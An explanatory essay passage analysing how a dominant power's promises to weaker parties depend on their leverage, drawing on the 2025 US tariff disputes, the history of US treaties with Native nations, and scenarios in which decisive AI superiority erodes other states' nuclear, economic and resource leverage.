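Many governments gave way. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its goods and suspended its plans to retaliate. Japan accepted a similar rate. Such deals resemble a reform that Carvalho and colleagues call optimal appeasement, in which weaker countries give the leader just enough extra to keep it inside the rules. In the earlier example, a leader with a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing its place preferred to drop the rules. It would keep them if it got 105.5 a year and the other country got 94.5, which is still much more than the 80 the other country would get without rules. The 2025 deals were less reassuring, because the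 United States made no binding commitment to ask for nothing more.

China had more success. When the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025, China raised its own to 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. In May each government cut its new tariffs by 115 percentage points. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Three weeks later the United States agreed to lower its tariffs by another 10 points and suspend a new export restriction for a year, while China suspended the October controls.

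China did not win everything, and such high tariffs were also hurting American importers. But China, which controlled rare earths that the United States could not quickly replace, got more from it than the 132 countries that asked it to obey the rules. This is what we would expect if restraint depends on leverage. China may lose that leverage, since the United States now has a strong reason to develop other sources of rare earths.

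The Greenland case is harder to interpret. Trump withdrew the tariff threat within days, after announcing the framework of an agreement with NATO's secretary general. European governments had been discussing whether to revive their suspended tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, American share prices had fallen sharply, and several Republicans had objected. Any of these could have changed his mind. Foreign pressure also often works through domestic opposition. Frieden notes that governments facing Trump's tariffs routinely retaliate against goods and regions that matter to the Republican Party.

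Other countries are also arranging to depend less on the United States. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, expects most countries other than the United States and China to gather around large regional trade agreements. Carvalho and colleagues consider a version of this, a WTO without its most disruptive member. The rules would be easier to sustain without that country's market power, but they would be worth less to the remaining members, who would lose its market.

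Diversifying in this way protects weaker states from American threats, but it restrains the United States only to the extent that Washington values the trade and influence it would lose. A country that builds its own payment system removes a tool the hegemon was using against it, while a country that controls rare earths can withhold something the hegemon needs.

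## What happened to US treaties with Native nations as the balance of power shifted?

China won concessions in 2025 because it could withhold something that the United States could not quickly replace. The history of American treaties with Native nations shows what can happen to agreements as the weaker side loses that ability. From the 1780s to the early twentieth century, US officials made hundreds of written agreements with Native governments. The basic bargain, which changed little, was that a nation gave up land in return for money or goods and a guarantee of the land it kept. Over the same period, Native nations lost most of their power to make the United States regret breaking a promise. Few other records cover so many agreements between the same kinds of party during such a large shift in power.

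In the 1790s Native nations had considerable power. The new republic had little money and a very small army, and Native nations could ally themselves with Britain or Spain. In 1791 a confederacy of nations north of the Ohio River killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote the next year that his country found "an Indian war too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few settlers who had intruded on Native land. Buying land was cheaper than fighting for it. Federal law favoured the government in these purchases, because from 1790 Native nations could lawfully sell land only by a public treaty under federal authority, which left them with a single buyer.

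By the 1820s, Native nations had lost much of this leverage. Britain had stopped supporting its Native allies after the War of 1812, and Spain had ceded Florida. The settler population was growing fast, from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million by 1870.

### Harsher terms from the 1820s

For *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling digitised nearly 600 documents from 1784 to 1911 to trace how treaty terms changed. The Senate ratified only about 368 treaties, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Spirling's total is larger because it also includes unratified treaties and the later agreements, statutes and executive orders through which the United States acquired land.

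Spirling's software measured how similar each document's wording was to that of the others, then found the single line along which the texts differed most. This procedure cannot show what the line means, so he used well-known examples from the historical literature to identify one end as mild and the other as harsh, meaning that the Native signatories had to give up more land and resources. He then checked this reading against the documents' wording.

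The average treaty became markedly harsher in the 1820s, and terms kept worsening over the century. Historians had often treated 1871 as the turning point because Congress changed the procedure that year. Members of the House of Representatives resented having to fund treaties that only the president and the Senate had approved. They added a sentence to a spending bill declaring that the United States would no longer recognise any tribe as an independent nation with which it could make treaties. According to American Indian magazine, nobody consulted any Native leaders. Congress left existing treaties in force, and both chambers had a say in new agreements from then on.

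Spirling found little sign that the new procedure affected the terms. In a summary of the article, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, he concludes that when one side has overwhelming economic and military power, "specific institutional arrangements make little difference" to what the weaker side gets.

That conclusion is broader than his test supports. The 1871 reform changed which American politicians approved an agreement, but it gave Native nations no new vote, veto or court. It also came when the terms were already harsh and had less room to get worse. The result is good evidence that changing who approves agreements on the stronger side does not protect the weaker side, but it is weaker evidence about institutions that let the weaker side block decisions.

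By the time of the 1871 debate, Ely Parker, the commissioner of Indian affairs and a Tonawanda Seneca, had urged Congress to stop making treaties. He described a treaty as a compact between sovereign powers, each with "sufficient authority and force to compel a compliance with the obligations incurred". Native nations no longer had that force, so he considered further treaties a "cruel farce". His reasoning resembles the idea of a self-enforcing agreement, but he treated the weaker side's inability to punish a breach as a reason to stop making treaty promises to it.

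### When did taking replace buying?

Even as the terms worsened, the government went on buying land long after it could have won most wars over it. In their 1994 article *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why it bought at some times and fought at others. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, restates their model, in which each side compares what it expects from a negotiated settlement with what it expects from a fight, counting the expense of each. If their combined gain from settling is positive, some price will satisfy both; if it is negative, they fight, or one attacks and the other retreats.

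An example with invented numbers shows how the outcome can change. Suppose some land is worth 100 to a Native nation and 100 to settlers. Each side loses 10 by negotiating. If they fight, the nation loses 15 and the settlers lose 30, and the winner gets the land.

| Situation | Lowest price the nation accepts | Highest price the settlers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds in a war | 45 | 70 |
| Settlers have an 80 per cent chance of winning | 15 | 40 |
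| The same odds, but taxpayers elsewhere fund the war | 15 | 10 |

At even odds, fighting is worth 35 to the Native nation (half of 100, less 15), so it needs a price of at least 45 to cover that plus its negotiating costs of 10. When the settlers become stronger, the price falls, but a sale still makes sense because a war would waste resources on both sides. The sale collapses in the last case because the people who want the land no longer pay for any of the fighting, even though the war still uses up 45 in total.

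Wood (1992) found evidence for the fall in price in *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis at Montana State University. He used US treaties to test a theory of force in negotiated settlements and concluded that the government had used its superior military strength to pay less for Native land. Anderson chaired his thesis committee, so this is not an entirely independent check on the raid-or-trade account. By the twentieth century the government had paid some $800 million for Native land, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. The total is weak evidence of whether the prices were fair, since the sellers often knew they would otherwise lose the land by force.

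Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles as evidence of the shift from buying to fighting. According to John Tierney's summary in a New York Times column, excerpted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and the number of battles soared after the Civil War. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' short account of their article, dates the end of the mostly peaceful period a little earlier, to about 1830.

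They put much of the blame on the standing army. When settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, they had good reason to negotiate. A permanent army let settlers pass the expense to taxpayers, as in the last row of the table, and created professional soldiers who stood to gain from war.

The standing army probably helps explain why fighting increased, but it came too late to explain why treaty terms hardened in the 1820s. Tierney dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and the Independent Institute's article dates the change from militias to the end of the Civil War. Local forces were not reliably peaceful either. *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010), a History News Network essay criticizing the Institute's article, points to the Sand Creek massacre of 1864, in which troops attacked Cheyennes camped under army protection. Most of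 the attackers were Colorado volunteers who had enlisted for 100 days, and a federal army inquiry condemned their actions.

The United States kept making treaties with Native nations even as it fought them. The Senate ratified 59 in the 1860s, when the fighting was already intense. Many late treaties ended or averted a war, so a treaty from that decade does not necessarily indicate peaceful exchange.

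### The promise of the Black Hills

Spirling's scale measures how harsh the terms of each new document were, not whether the United States kept its earlier promises. A Native nation that sold land cheaply because it feared a war made a bad bargain, but the sale itself broke no promise. In practice, harsh terms and broken promises are hard to separate, because the government often broke a treaty by pressing for a harsher one to replace it.

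Treaties were easy for the United States to break because the Native side usually gave up its land at the start, while the United States paid in annual instalments and promised to respect the remaining land for ever. Once settlers had occupied the ceded land, the nation could no longer withhold it if the United States missed a payment. In 1851 the Dakota ceded most of southern Minnesota in return for payments over fifty years. In 1862 the money was late and many Dakota were starving, which helped start a war. Congress then cancelled the treaties and the remaining payments.

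Native nations negotiated the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 under much better conditions. Lakota, Cheyenne and Arapaho fighters had spent two years attacking the forts that protected a trail to the Montana goldfields. The United States agreed to abandon the forts. It set aside a large reservation west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux, the group of nations that includes the Lakota, and promised to keep unauthorised outsiders away. The treaty also included a veto over later cessions of this land, which would be valid only if three-quarters of the adult men signed.

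In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills, and miners rushed in. The army removed some of them at first. The government then tried to buy the hills for $6 million, but the Lakota refused. Late in 1875 President Grant's administration quietly stopped keeping miners out and ordered the Lakota living away from the government's agencies to report to one by the end of January 1876. When many did not, the army attacked.

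The Lakota and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but by then they had little lasting leverage. The bison herds were collapsing, and many Lakota depended on rations from the same government that wanted their land. That August, Congress voted to stop the rations until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Commissioners collected signatures from only about a tenth of the adult men, far short of the three-quarters required by the 1868 treaty. Congress enacted the cession anyway in February 1877.

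The promise had lasted less than a decade. In the repeated-dealing formula, gold had raised what the United States could gain by breaking its word, and hunger had reduced what the Lakota could do in response. The veto is a better test of Spirling's conclusion than the 1871 reform, because it gave the weaker side a formal right to refuse. American officials knew the rule and tried to collect the signatures it required, but they went ahead when they couldn't get them.

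### Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had a similar veto under an 1867 treaty. In 1892 federal commissioners gathered signatures for an agreement to divide their reservation into individual plots and sell the rest to settlers. Many signers said that interpreters had misled them, and the nations maintained that the signatures fell short of the required three-quarters of the men. Congress enacted a revised version in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued Ethan Hitchcock, the secretary of the interior.

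In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf. It held that Congress had full authority over Native nations' affairs and could override a treaty, and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith. The justices therefore did not examine whether the signatures were genuine or whether there were enough of them. The government had opened the land to settlers two years earlier.

Congress could also override a treaty with a foreign government by passing a later law, as the Court had held in 1889 in a case involving a treaty with China. But a foreign government could retaliate, for example by restricting trade. The Kiowa had no comparable response, so after losing in an American court they had almost nothing else to try.

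### Late and partial remedies

A favourable ruling might not have helped them either. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court had held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but President Andrew Jackson continued to support removal. In 1835 federal officials signed a removal treaty with a small group of Cherokees who had no authority from their government. In 1838 the army forced most of the nation to move west, and thousands died.

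American courts have since enforced some of these treaties, which is the best evidence that promises to a powerless party can be worth something. The Sioux began trying to sue over the Black Hills in the early twentieth century. Congress had barred treaty claims from the court that normally heard claims against the government, so each nation needed a special act to sue. The Sioux got one in 1920 and lost their case in 1942. Congress created a commission for such claims in 1946, and in 1978 it passed another law that let the courts hear the Black Hills claim again.

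In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the United States had taken the Black Hills without fair payment. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus simple interest at 5 per cent a year. The total was about $105 million, less than 0.02 per cent of federal spending in 1980. Compound interest at the same rate would have produced about $2.6 billion. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and the untouched fund has since grown to more than $1 billion.

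Treaties in the Pacific Northwest produced a more useful remedy. In 1854 and 1855 several nations in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. The state later restricted their fishing and arrested people who defied it. In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that the treaties entitled the nations to take as much as half of the available fish, many times what they had been catching. State officials and commercial fishermen resisted so stubbornly that the federal court took over much of the job of regulating the fishery. The Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling in 1979.

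In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that Congress had never ended the reservation it promised the Creek Nation in the 1830s. Oklahoma therefore had no power to prosecute Native people for crimes committed on the reservation, which includes most of Tulsa. The ruling did not return any privately owned land, and the majority accepted that Congress could abolish the reservation if it said so clearly. Two years later, the Court narrowed the ruling's practical effect by letting the state prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native victims on such land.

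In the fishing case and in McGirt, the losing side was a state, and the federal government could make it comply. In the Black Hills case, the federal government itself had broken the treaty. The Sioux could sue only with its consent, and they were offered money instead of the land. So these cases provide less reassurance about promises that only the strongest party can enforce against itself.

All of these rulings came long after the nations had lost the military power that had won them the treaties, so something other than fear of war must have moved the judges and the officials who obeyed them. By then, however, the United States had to give up much less to honour its promises than it would have in 1877, because settlers and their descendants had held most of the land for generations and the courts did not remove them.

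The US government may have encouraged some settlement to protect itself against possible court challenges by Native nations. Allen and Leonard argue in *Late Homesteading* that it used settlers to secure its hold on land it had acquired by questionable means. They note that most homesteading, in which the government gave public land to people who settled on it, took place in the early twentieth century, after the wars with Native nations were over.

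The United States could make reliable promises about land to other people. Murtazashvili's *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands* describes a government that gave millions of settlers secure titles while leaving Native nations' land exposed to seizure. The settlers could vote, and they had enough political influence to get Congress to legalise their claims even when they had occupied public land illegally.

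### Other explanations for the decline

Other conditions changed along with military power. Epidemics killed large numbers of Native people whether or not the United States kept its treaties. Racial ideology also hardened, and many officials who broke promises did not regard Native people as equals owed the same good faith as Europeans. The timing in Spirling's study fits a loss of bargaining power, but his comparison cannot fully separate that loss from these other changes. A hegemon might treat a weak state better if the hegemon's people saw that state's citizens as more like themselves.

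The federal government also had limited control over its own citizens. In 1851 its agents signed 18 treaties with more than 100 nations in California, reserving about 8.5 million acres for them. The Senate rejected all 18 and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without payment. Senator John Weller of California said that once miners wanted the reserved land, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". Weller had an interest in saying so, but settlers repeatedly occupied Native land before the government had bought it, then pressed Congress to accept the result.

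What happened to Native land depended partly on how badly Americans wanted it. When officials pressed Native communities in Michigan to move west in the late 1830s, only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. The United States was far stronger than they were, but fewer settlers wanted land there than in Georgia. Government pressure on Native nations also eased during most of the depressions that followed nineteenth-century financial panics.

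Native nations lost so much leverage partly because the United States wanted their land. The colonial fur trade had depended on willing Native hunters, and traders who cheated them could lose their supply. Settlers who wanted farmland or gold only needed the Native owners to leave.

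## Which leverage would decisive AI superiority remove?

Advanced AI could change what a hegemon needs from other states, as the shift from furs to farmland did in North America, but far faster. It would reduce those states' leverage (c − d in the earlier formula) if it replaced what they supply or protected the hegemon from the harm they could do.

Recent assessments do not treat this as automatic. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how the United States or China might gain or lose influence with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Researchers at OpenAI argued in February 2026 that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic changes have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock built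 for merchant ships that also let European navies threaten countries they could not reach before.

### Conventional retaliation

Most states could answer an attack only with conventional forces. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the American advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 or 30 years of military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The war killed 292 members of the American-led coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis.

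But the coalition only had to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and did not try to govern Iraq. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States had clear technological dominance in Vietnam and over the Taliban, yet lost both wars. Ordinary forces might therefore give a weak state little leverage against the loss of a port, but more against foreign rule over its whole population. Automated surveillance and policing could erode that leverage too.

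### What a disarming strike requires

Nuclear weapons give a state much stronger leverage. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of AI-enabled dominance by whether adversaries keep a secure second strike. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the deterrents too.

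In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) lists six conditions that an attacker must meet simultaneously. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. Most of the countermeasures below come from their interview.

| What the attacker must do | How AI might help | What the defender can do |
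|---|---|---|
| Strike before the defender launches on warning | Confuse or delay warning systems | Build redundant systems, or arrange for retaliation without orders from the capital |
| Destroy every submarine at sea | Combine data from sonar, radar satellites and underwater drones | Jam sensors, play recorded submarine noise, patrol in protected home waters |
| Destroy every mobile launcher | Search satellite images and intercepted signals | Use netting, tunnels and decoys, and move under cloud |
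| Destroy every silo | Improve the accuracy of missiles | Build more silos |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Make interceptors cheaper and better at spotting decoys | Fire many missiles and decoys at once, or deliver weapons by sea |
| Overcome leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons | Make strikes precise enough for small warheads with little fallout | Keep the attacker unsure that the strike would work |

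Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years' lead would be enough to meet the technical conditions. He imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that infiltrate and sabotage nuclear forces, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

Stopping most of the weapons would not be enough. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons on separate launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

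| Chance of stopping each weapon | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99 per cent | 3 | 5 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.3 | 74 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.03 | 97 per cent |

An attacker could stop 99.9 per cent of the weapons by destroying 99 per cent in a first strike and intercepting nine-tenths of the rest. However, assuming that each weapon's survival is independent of the others' makes the attack look easier in one respect. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin an otherwise successful strike.

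Strategists also disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal an attack must destroy to be useful. Under the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, an attack that leaves a tenth of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons intact is useless to the United States, because the remaining weapons could still devastate it. Advocates of "damage limitation", long US policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If they are right, AI could reduce a nuclear state's leverage long before it made a perfect strike possible.

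### Would AI make such a strike affordable?

Pimpale's case depends more on cost than on new physics. In his illustration, each additional missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side that builds missiles wins. He expects that AI could cut the leader's costs for military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. But that would only lower the interceptor's cost to that of the missile. In his example of a leader that can profitably outbuild its rival, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredth of the original price.

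Pimpale's evidence for the savings comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI eliminated both, spending would fall by roughly a half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to save 70 to 80 per cent of what remained, which includes welding, assembly and purchased parts. Pimpale thinks parts would become cheaper too, because much of their price reflects engineering and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but the accounts are not enough to establish it.

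Winter-Levy and Lalwani put more weight on obstacles that money may not remove. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for every submarine at the same time. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Winter-Levy and Lalwani find cyberattacks on command networks the hardest kind of attack to assess.

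An attacker also cannot rehearse, because testing malware on the real command network or practising the destruction of every submarine would appear to start the war. Lalwani asks whether a president would stake the country on an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's weapons were. She cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could improve deception enough to offset better detection.

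### How quickly could the defender adapt?

Most of these countermeasures take time, so the outcome depends on whether the leader gains new abilities faster than its rival can respond. Winter-Levy says the Americans were unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, partly because the Soviet navy adapted slowly, although they never came close to finding them all. AI might give the leader a similar temporary advantage, and the rival might not notice if it came from software that analysed existing intelligence better, which would be invisible, rather than from millions of new ocean sensors.

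In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that there will be a sudden leap of this kind. He expects progress to come through many small steps and to be "jagged", with AI far ahead in some fields and weak in others, so no single moment would offer absolute hegemony. That conclusion depends on his forecast about the speed of progress. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the opposite view. It argues that nuclear weapons give a state time to build a more resilient force, but that a state without a comparable AI base will not build one fast enough.

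The contest would be dangerous even if nobody won it. States that doubted they could retaliate after a first strike might disperse their launchers or let local commanders fire without orders. Horowitz (2026) similarly expects states to integrate AI into their forces more dangerously the less confident they are that they could retaliate.

A nuclear deterrent also helps enforce only some promises. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power to coerce Russia on the matters Russian leaders care about most, because they can threaten to risk nuclear war. They could hardly make the same threat over a late payment, since carrying it out would destroy Russia too. Nuclear weapons can therefore do much more to enforce a hegemon's promise to leave a country alone than its promise to share wealth. The great majority of states have no nuclear weapons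 and could enforce neither promise this way.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A hegemon that cannot disarm its rivals might still stop needing them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how this could happen without an attack. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output. The growth rate rises as the economy expands, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one.

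The example below uses Forethought's growth equation with invented numbers. The leader begins with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 6 per cent a year, while everyone else begins with 40 per cent and grows at 4 per cent. Each rate then rises in proportion to output.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 per cent |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 per cent |
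| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 per cent |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 per cent |

The equation soon gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. It also leaves out trade and the copying of technology. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single economy, and the leader pulls ahead only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

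The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc is a likelier candidate than a single country. Its smaller members would have considerable leverage while the bloc needed them to stay above half, but they would lose that leverage once the leading member passed half by itself.

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower whose AI, deployment and hardware affect one another. In thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, the follower caught up about a fifth of the time. In the rest, the forces driving the two apart were stronger. The leader had at least a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of all runs, depending on the scenario.

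These shares depend on the values Sytsma chose to sample, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the parameter that determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself uniformly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, which means five-eighths of the runs assumed that it does. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The other 4 per cent show that ordinary reinvestment can produce the same result, but under narrower conditions.

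Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by intervening once the leader was five times richer. "Denial" means slowing the leader's research and hardware expansion, and "containment" means limiting the use of the leader's AI in other countries.

| Intervention | Hundredfold gaps avoided when the lead feeds on itself | Hundredfold gaps avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Strong denial | 12 per cent | 93 per cent |
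| Medium denial | 6 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Strong containment | 1 per cent | 19 per cent |

Earlier action helped most where the technological lead reinforced itself, though even then strong denial worked only about a quarter of the time. The model leaves out alliances and assumes the follower can impose such measures. Sytsma adds that an economic lead on this scale would not by itself let a country coerce others. According to Winter-Levy, North Korea has resisted the United States and South Korea, whose combined economies are about a thousand times larger.

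### What would the leader still need from abroad?

At first, AI might make some foreign partners more valuable. Forethought points out that abundant AI would do cognitive work, but most of the world's manual workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might guide German workers in building robots with German machines. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German firms might keep most of the gains, and the robots would be in Germany.

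This leverage might not last. Robots could take over manual work and build more robots domestically, and a country whose own machines met its needs would have less use for foreign customers. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers a world in which countries without frontier AI have "vanishingly little economic and political leverage", but warns that events may not follow its premises neatly.

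Leaving the world economy would still hurt a country at first. For example, to make advanced chips without foreign tools and suppliers, it would have to recreate steps that other countries have mastered. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, and argues that a country might accept this if rapid growth soon made up the loss.

In the repeated-dealing model, the transfer that a leader can credibly promise depends heavily on how long it would take to replace its partners. Suppose a leader earns 100 a year with trade, and breaking its promise would cut that to 33 until it had replaced them, after which it would earn 100 again. With δ at 0.9, the largest transfer it could credibly promise would be 60 a year if it could never replace them, 16 if this took three years, and 6 if it took one. If it replaced them gradually while still honouring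 the agreement, it could no longer credibly promise any transfer.

It is less clear whether a government would do so. It would have to stop its own companies from selling AI abroad, and a foreign competitor might take the business. Forethought thinks Americans might also object to making democratic allies poorer for the sake of dominance. It concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort.

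### Minerals, energy and sites

Mineral deposits and well-placed sites stay scarce even if a foreign country has better software. At least until the leading country found substitutes, rapid growth could make them more valuable and strengthen their owners, as rare earths strengthened China in 2025. According to a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, how long this leverage lasts depends on how many materials and factories a country needs before its robots can expand the economy by themselves. If the leading country could find enough at home, an embargo might fail.

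AI might also help a country find new mineral deposits, design substitutes or recycle the minerals it already has. Energy seems easier to replace than a rare mineral, since a large country can build solar farms and reactors at home, although construction takes time. Later, the leading country could seek resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought thinks space resources would help a dominant country stay dominant, but might not make a country dominant in the first place.

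Some sites could matter more during the transition. A network that tracked submarines throughout the oceans would need sensors in contested waters, where other states could sabotage them. Satellites would reduce that need but might not remove it.

Owning something valuable does not by itself give leverage, as the Lakota found when miners discovered gold in the Black Hills. A hegemon can take a mine if its owners cannot resist, so leverage from minerals and sites depends partly on the owners' ability to make seizing them difficult or less worthwhile. An owner that can destroy the mine or shut down a complicated plant has more leverage than one that can only refuse to sell.

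### Willing partners and alternative patrons

Willing compliance could matter much less to a hegemon if AI let it govern with fewer resources. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI-driven surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and Aschenbrenner expects lie detection good enough to find nearly all dissenters. Neither has evidence from a country under foreign rule. A hegemon would also have less need of people's ideas and effort if its AI systems supplied them. Until they did, the local workers who operate its foreign factories would have some power to withhold theirs.

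A weaker state can also threaten to side with a rival that offers the same technology and protection. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. The European Union, India, Japan and others hope to depend less on both by gaining an advantage in some part of the supply chain. Segal also notes that AI companies could cut off weaker states in disputes over tax or regulation, which is a more serious threat if no other supplier is as good.

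A decisive AI lead would weaken other states' option of siding with a rival in two ways. The rival would have less to offer them, and the hegemon would no longer have to offer them benefits to keep them from doing so. As long as China stays close to the frontier, smaller countries benefit from the competition even if they never build advanced AI themselves.

### Can the others catch up?

A state that builds or obtains advanced AI could recover several kinds of leverage at once. Researchers often measure how far such a state might lag behind the frontier by comparing closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The latest result, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covers hacking and other cyber abilities. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed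 models had six or seven months earlier.

The lag differs on other measures. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across many abilities, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may find it easier to prepare their models for tests they can see.

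These figures support the view that a leader would be ahead by months rather than decades. But they cover only models that companies have released, and a downloaded model is of limited use without enough computers to run it. Open-weight models also keep other countries close to the frontier only as long as some company near it is willing to release its weights.

A constant lag can produce a growing gap in wealth. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who spread out on a descent even though the time between them stays the same. A country six months ahead of another is only 1.5 per cent richer if output grows by 3 per cent a year, but 41 per cent richer if output doubles every year, and more than three times as rich if output grows tenfold every year.

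Copying has usually been easier than inventing, and an AI leader would struggle to keep its discoveries secret. Forethought cites OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which helped others reproduce the method by showing that spending more computation on each answer improved performance. The comment on Forethought's article replies that spying and leaks happen at human speed, so they might help much less against a country whose AI systems were making years of progress in months. Segal also thinks middle powers might never catch up if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves.

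### Leverage before the shift

A state that expects to lose its leverage can try to use it first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for complete dominance through AI, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on datacentres. Preventive measures like these have been considered before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

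Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. He also argues that neither would know exactly when the other had become dangerous enough to justify a war, and that whoever reached superintelligence first could block the attack. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the deterrent works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to get the message.

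Even an uncertain threat gives the leader some reason to make concessions. Suppose a successful AI project is worth 1,000 to the leading state, and sabotage has a one-in-five chance of destroying that value. The leader should be willing to concede up to 200 to prevent the attempt. It could promise its rival 20 a year forever, which is worth 200 today when δ is 0.9.

But suppose the leader can put its project out of the rival's reach after two years, and the rival then has no other leverage. The leader will make two payments, worth 38 in total, and stop. If that date were uncertain, some later payments would be credible. Once the rival can no longer threaten the project, the leader will keep its promise to pay only if the rival still has something else to withhold.

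The rival would therefore do better to demand benefits it can receive early and use later. It might ask for the means to build its own AI, or for time to make its nuclear forces harder to find. Limits on satellites and interceptors could help if escaping them would take the leader years of visible construction. Under the Fort Laramie treaty, the United States gave up its forts while Native fighters could still attack them, but it later broke its promise about the Black Hills.

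Pimpale thinks a leading state would have no incentive to sign a treaty that benefited only the state trailing it. This is probably true once the leading state has nothing to fear, but before then a treaty might spare it sabotage or war. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, the two should reach an agreement while both are still vulnerable.

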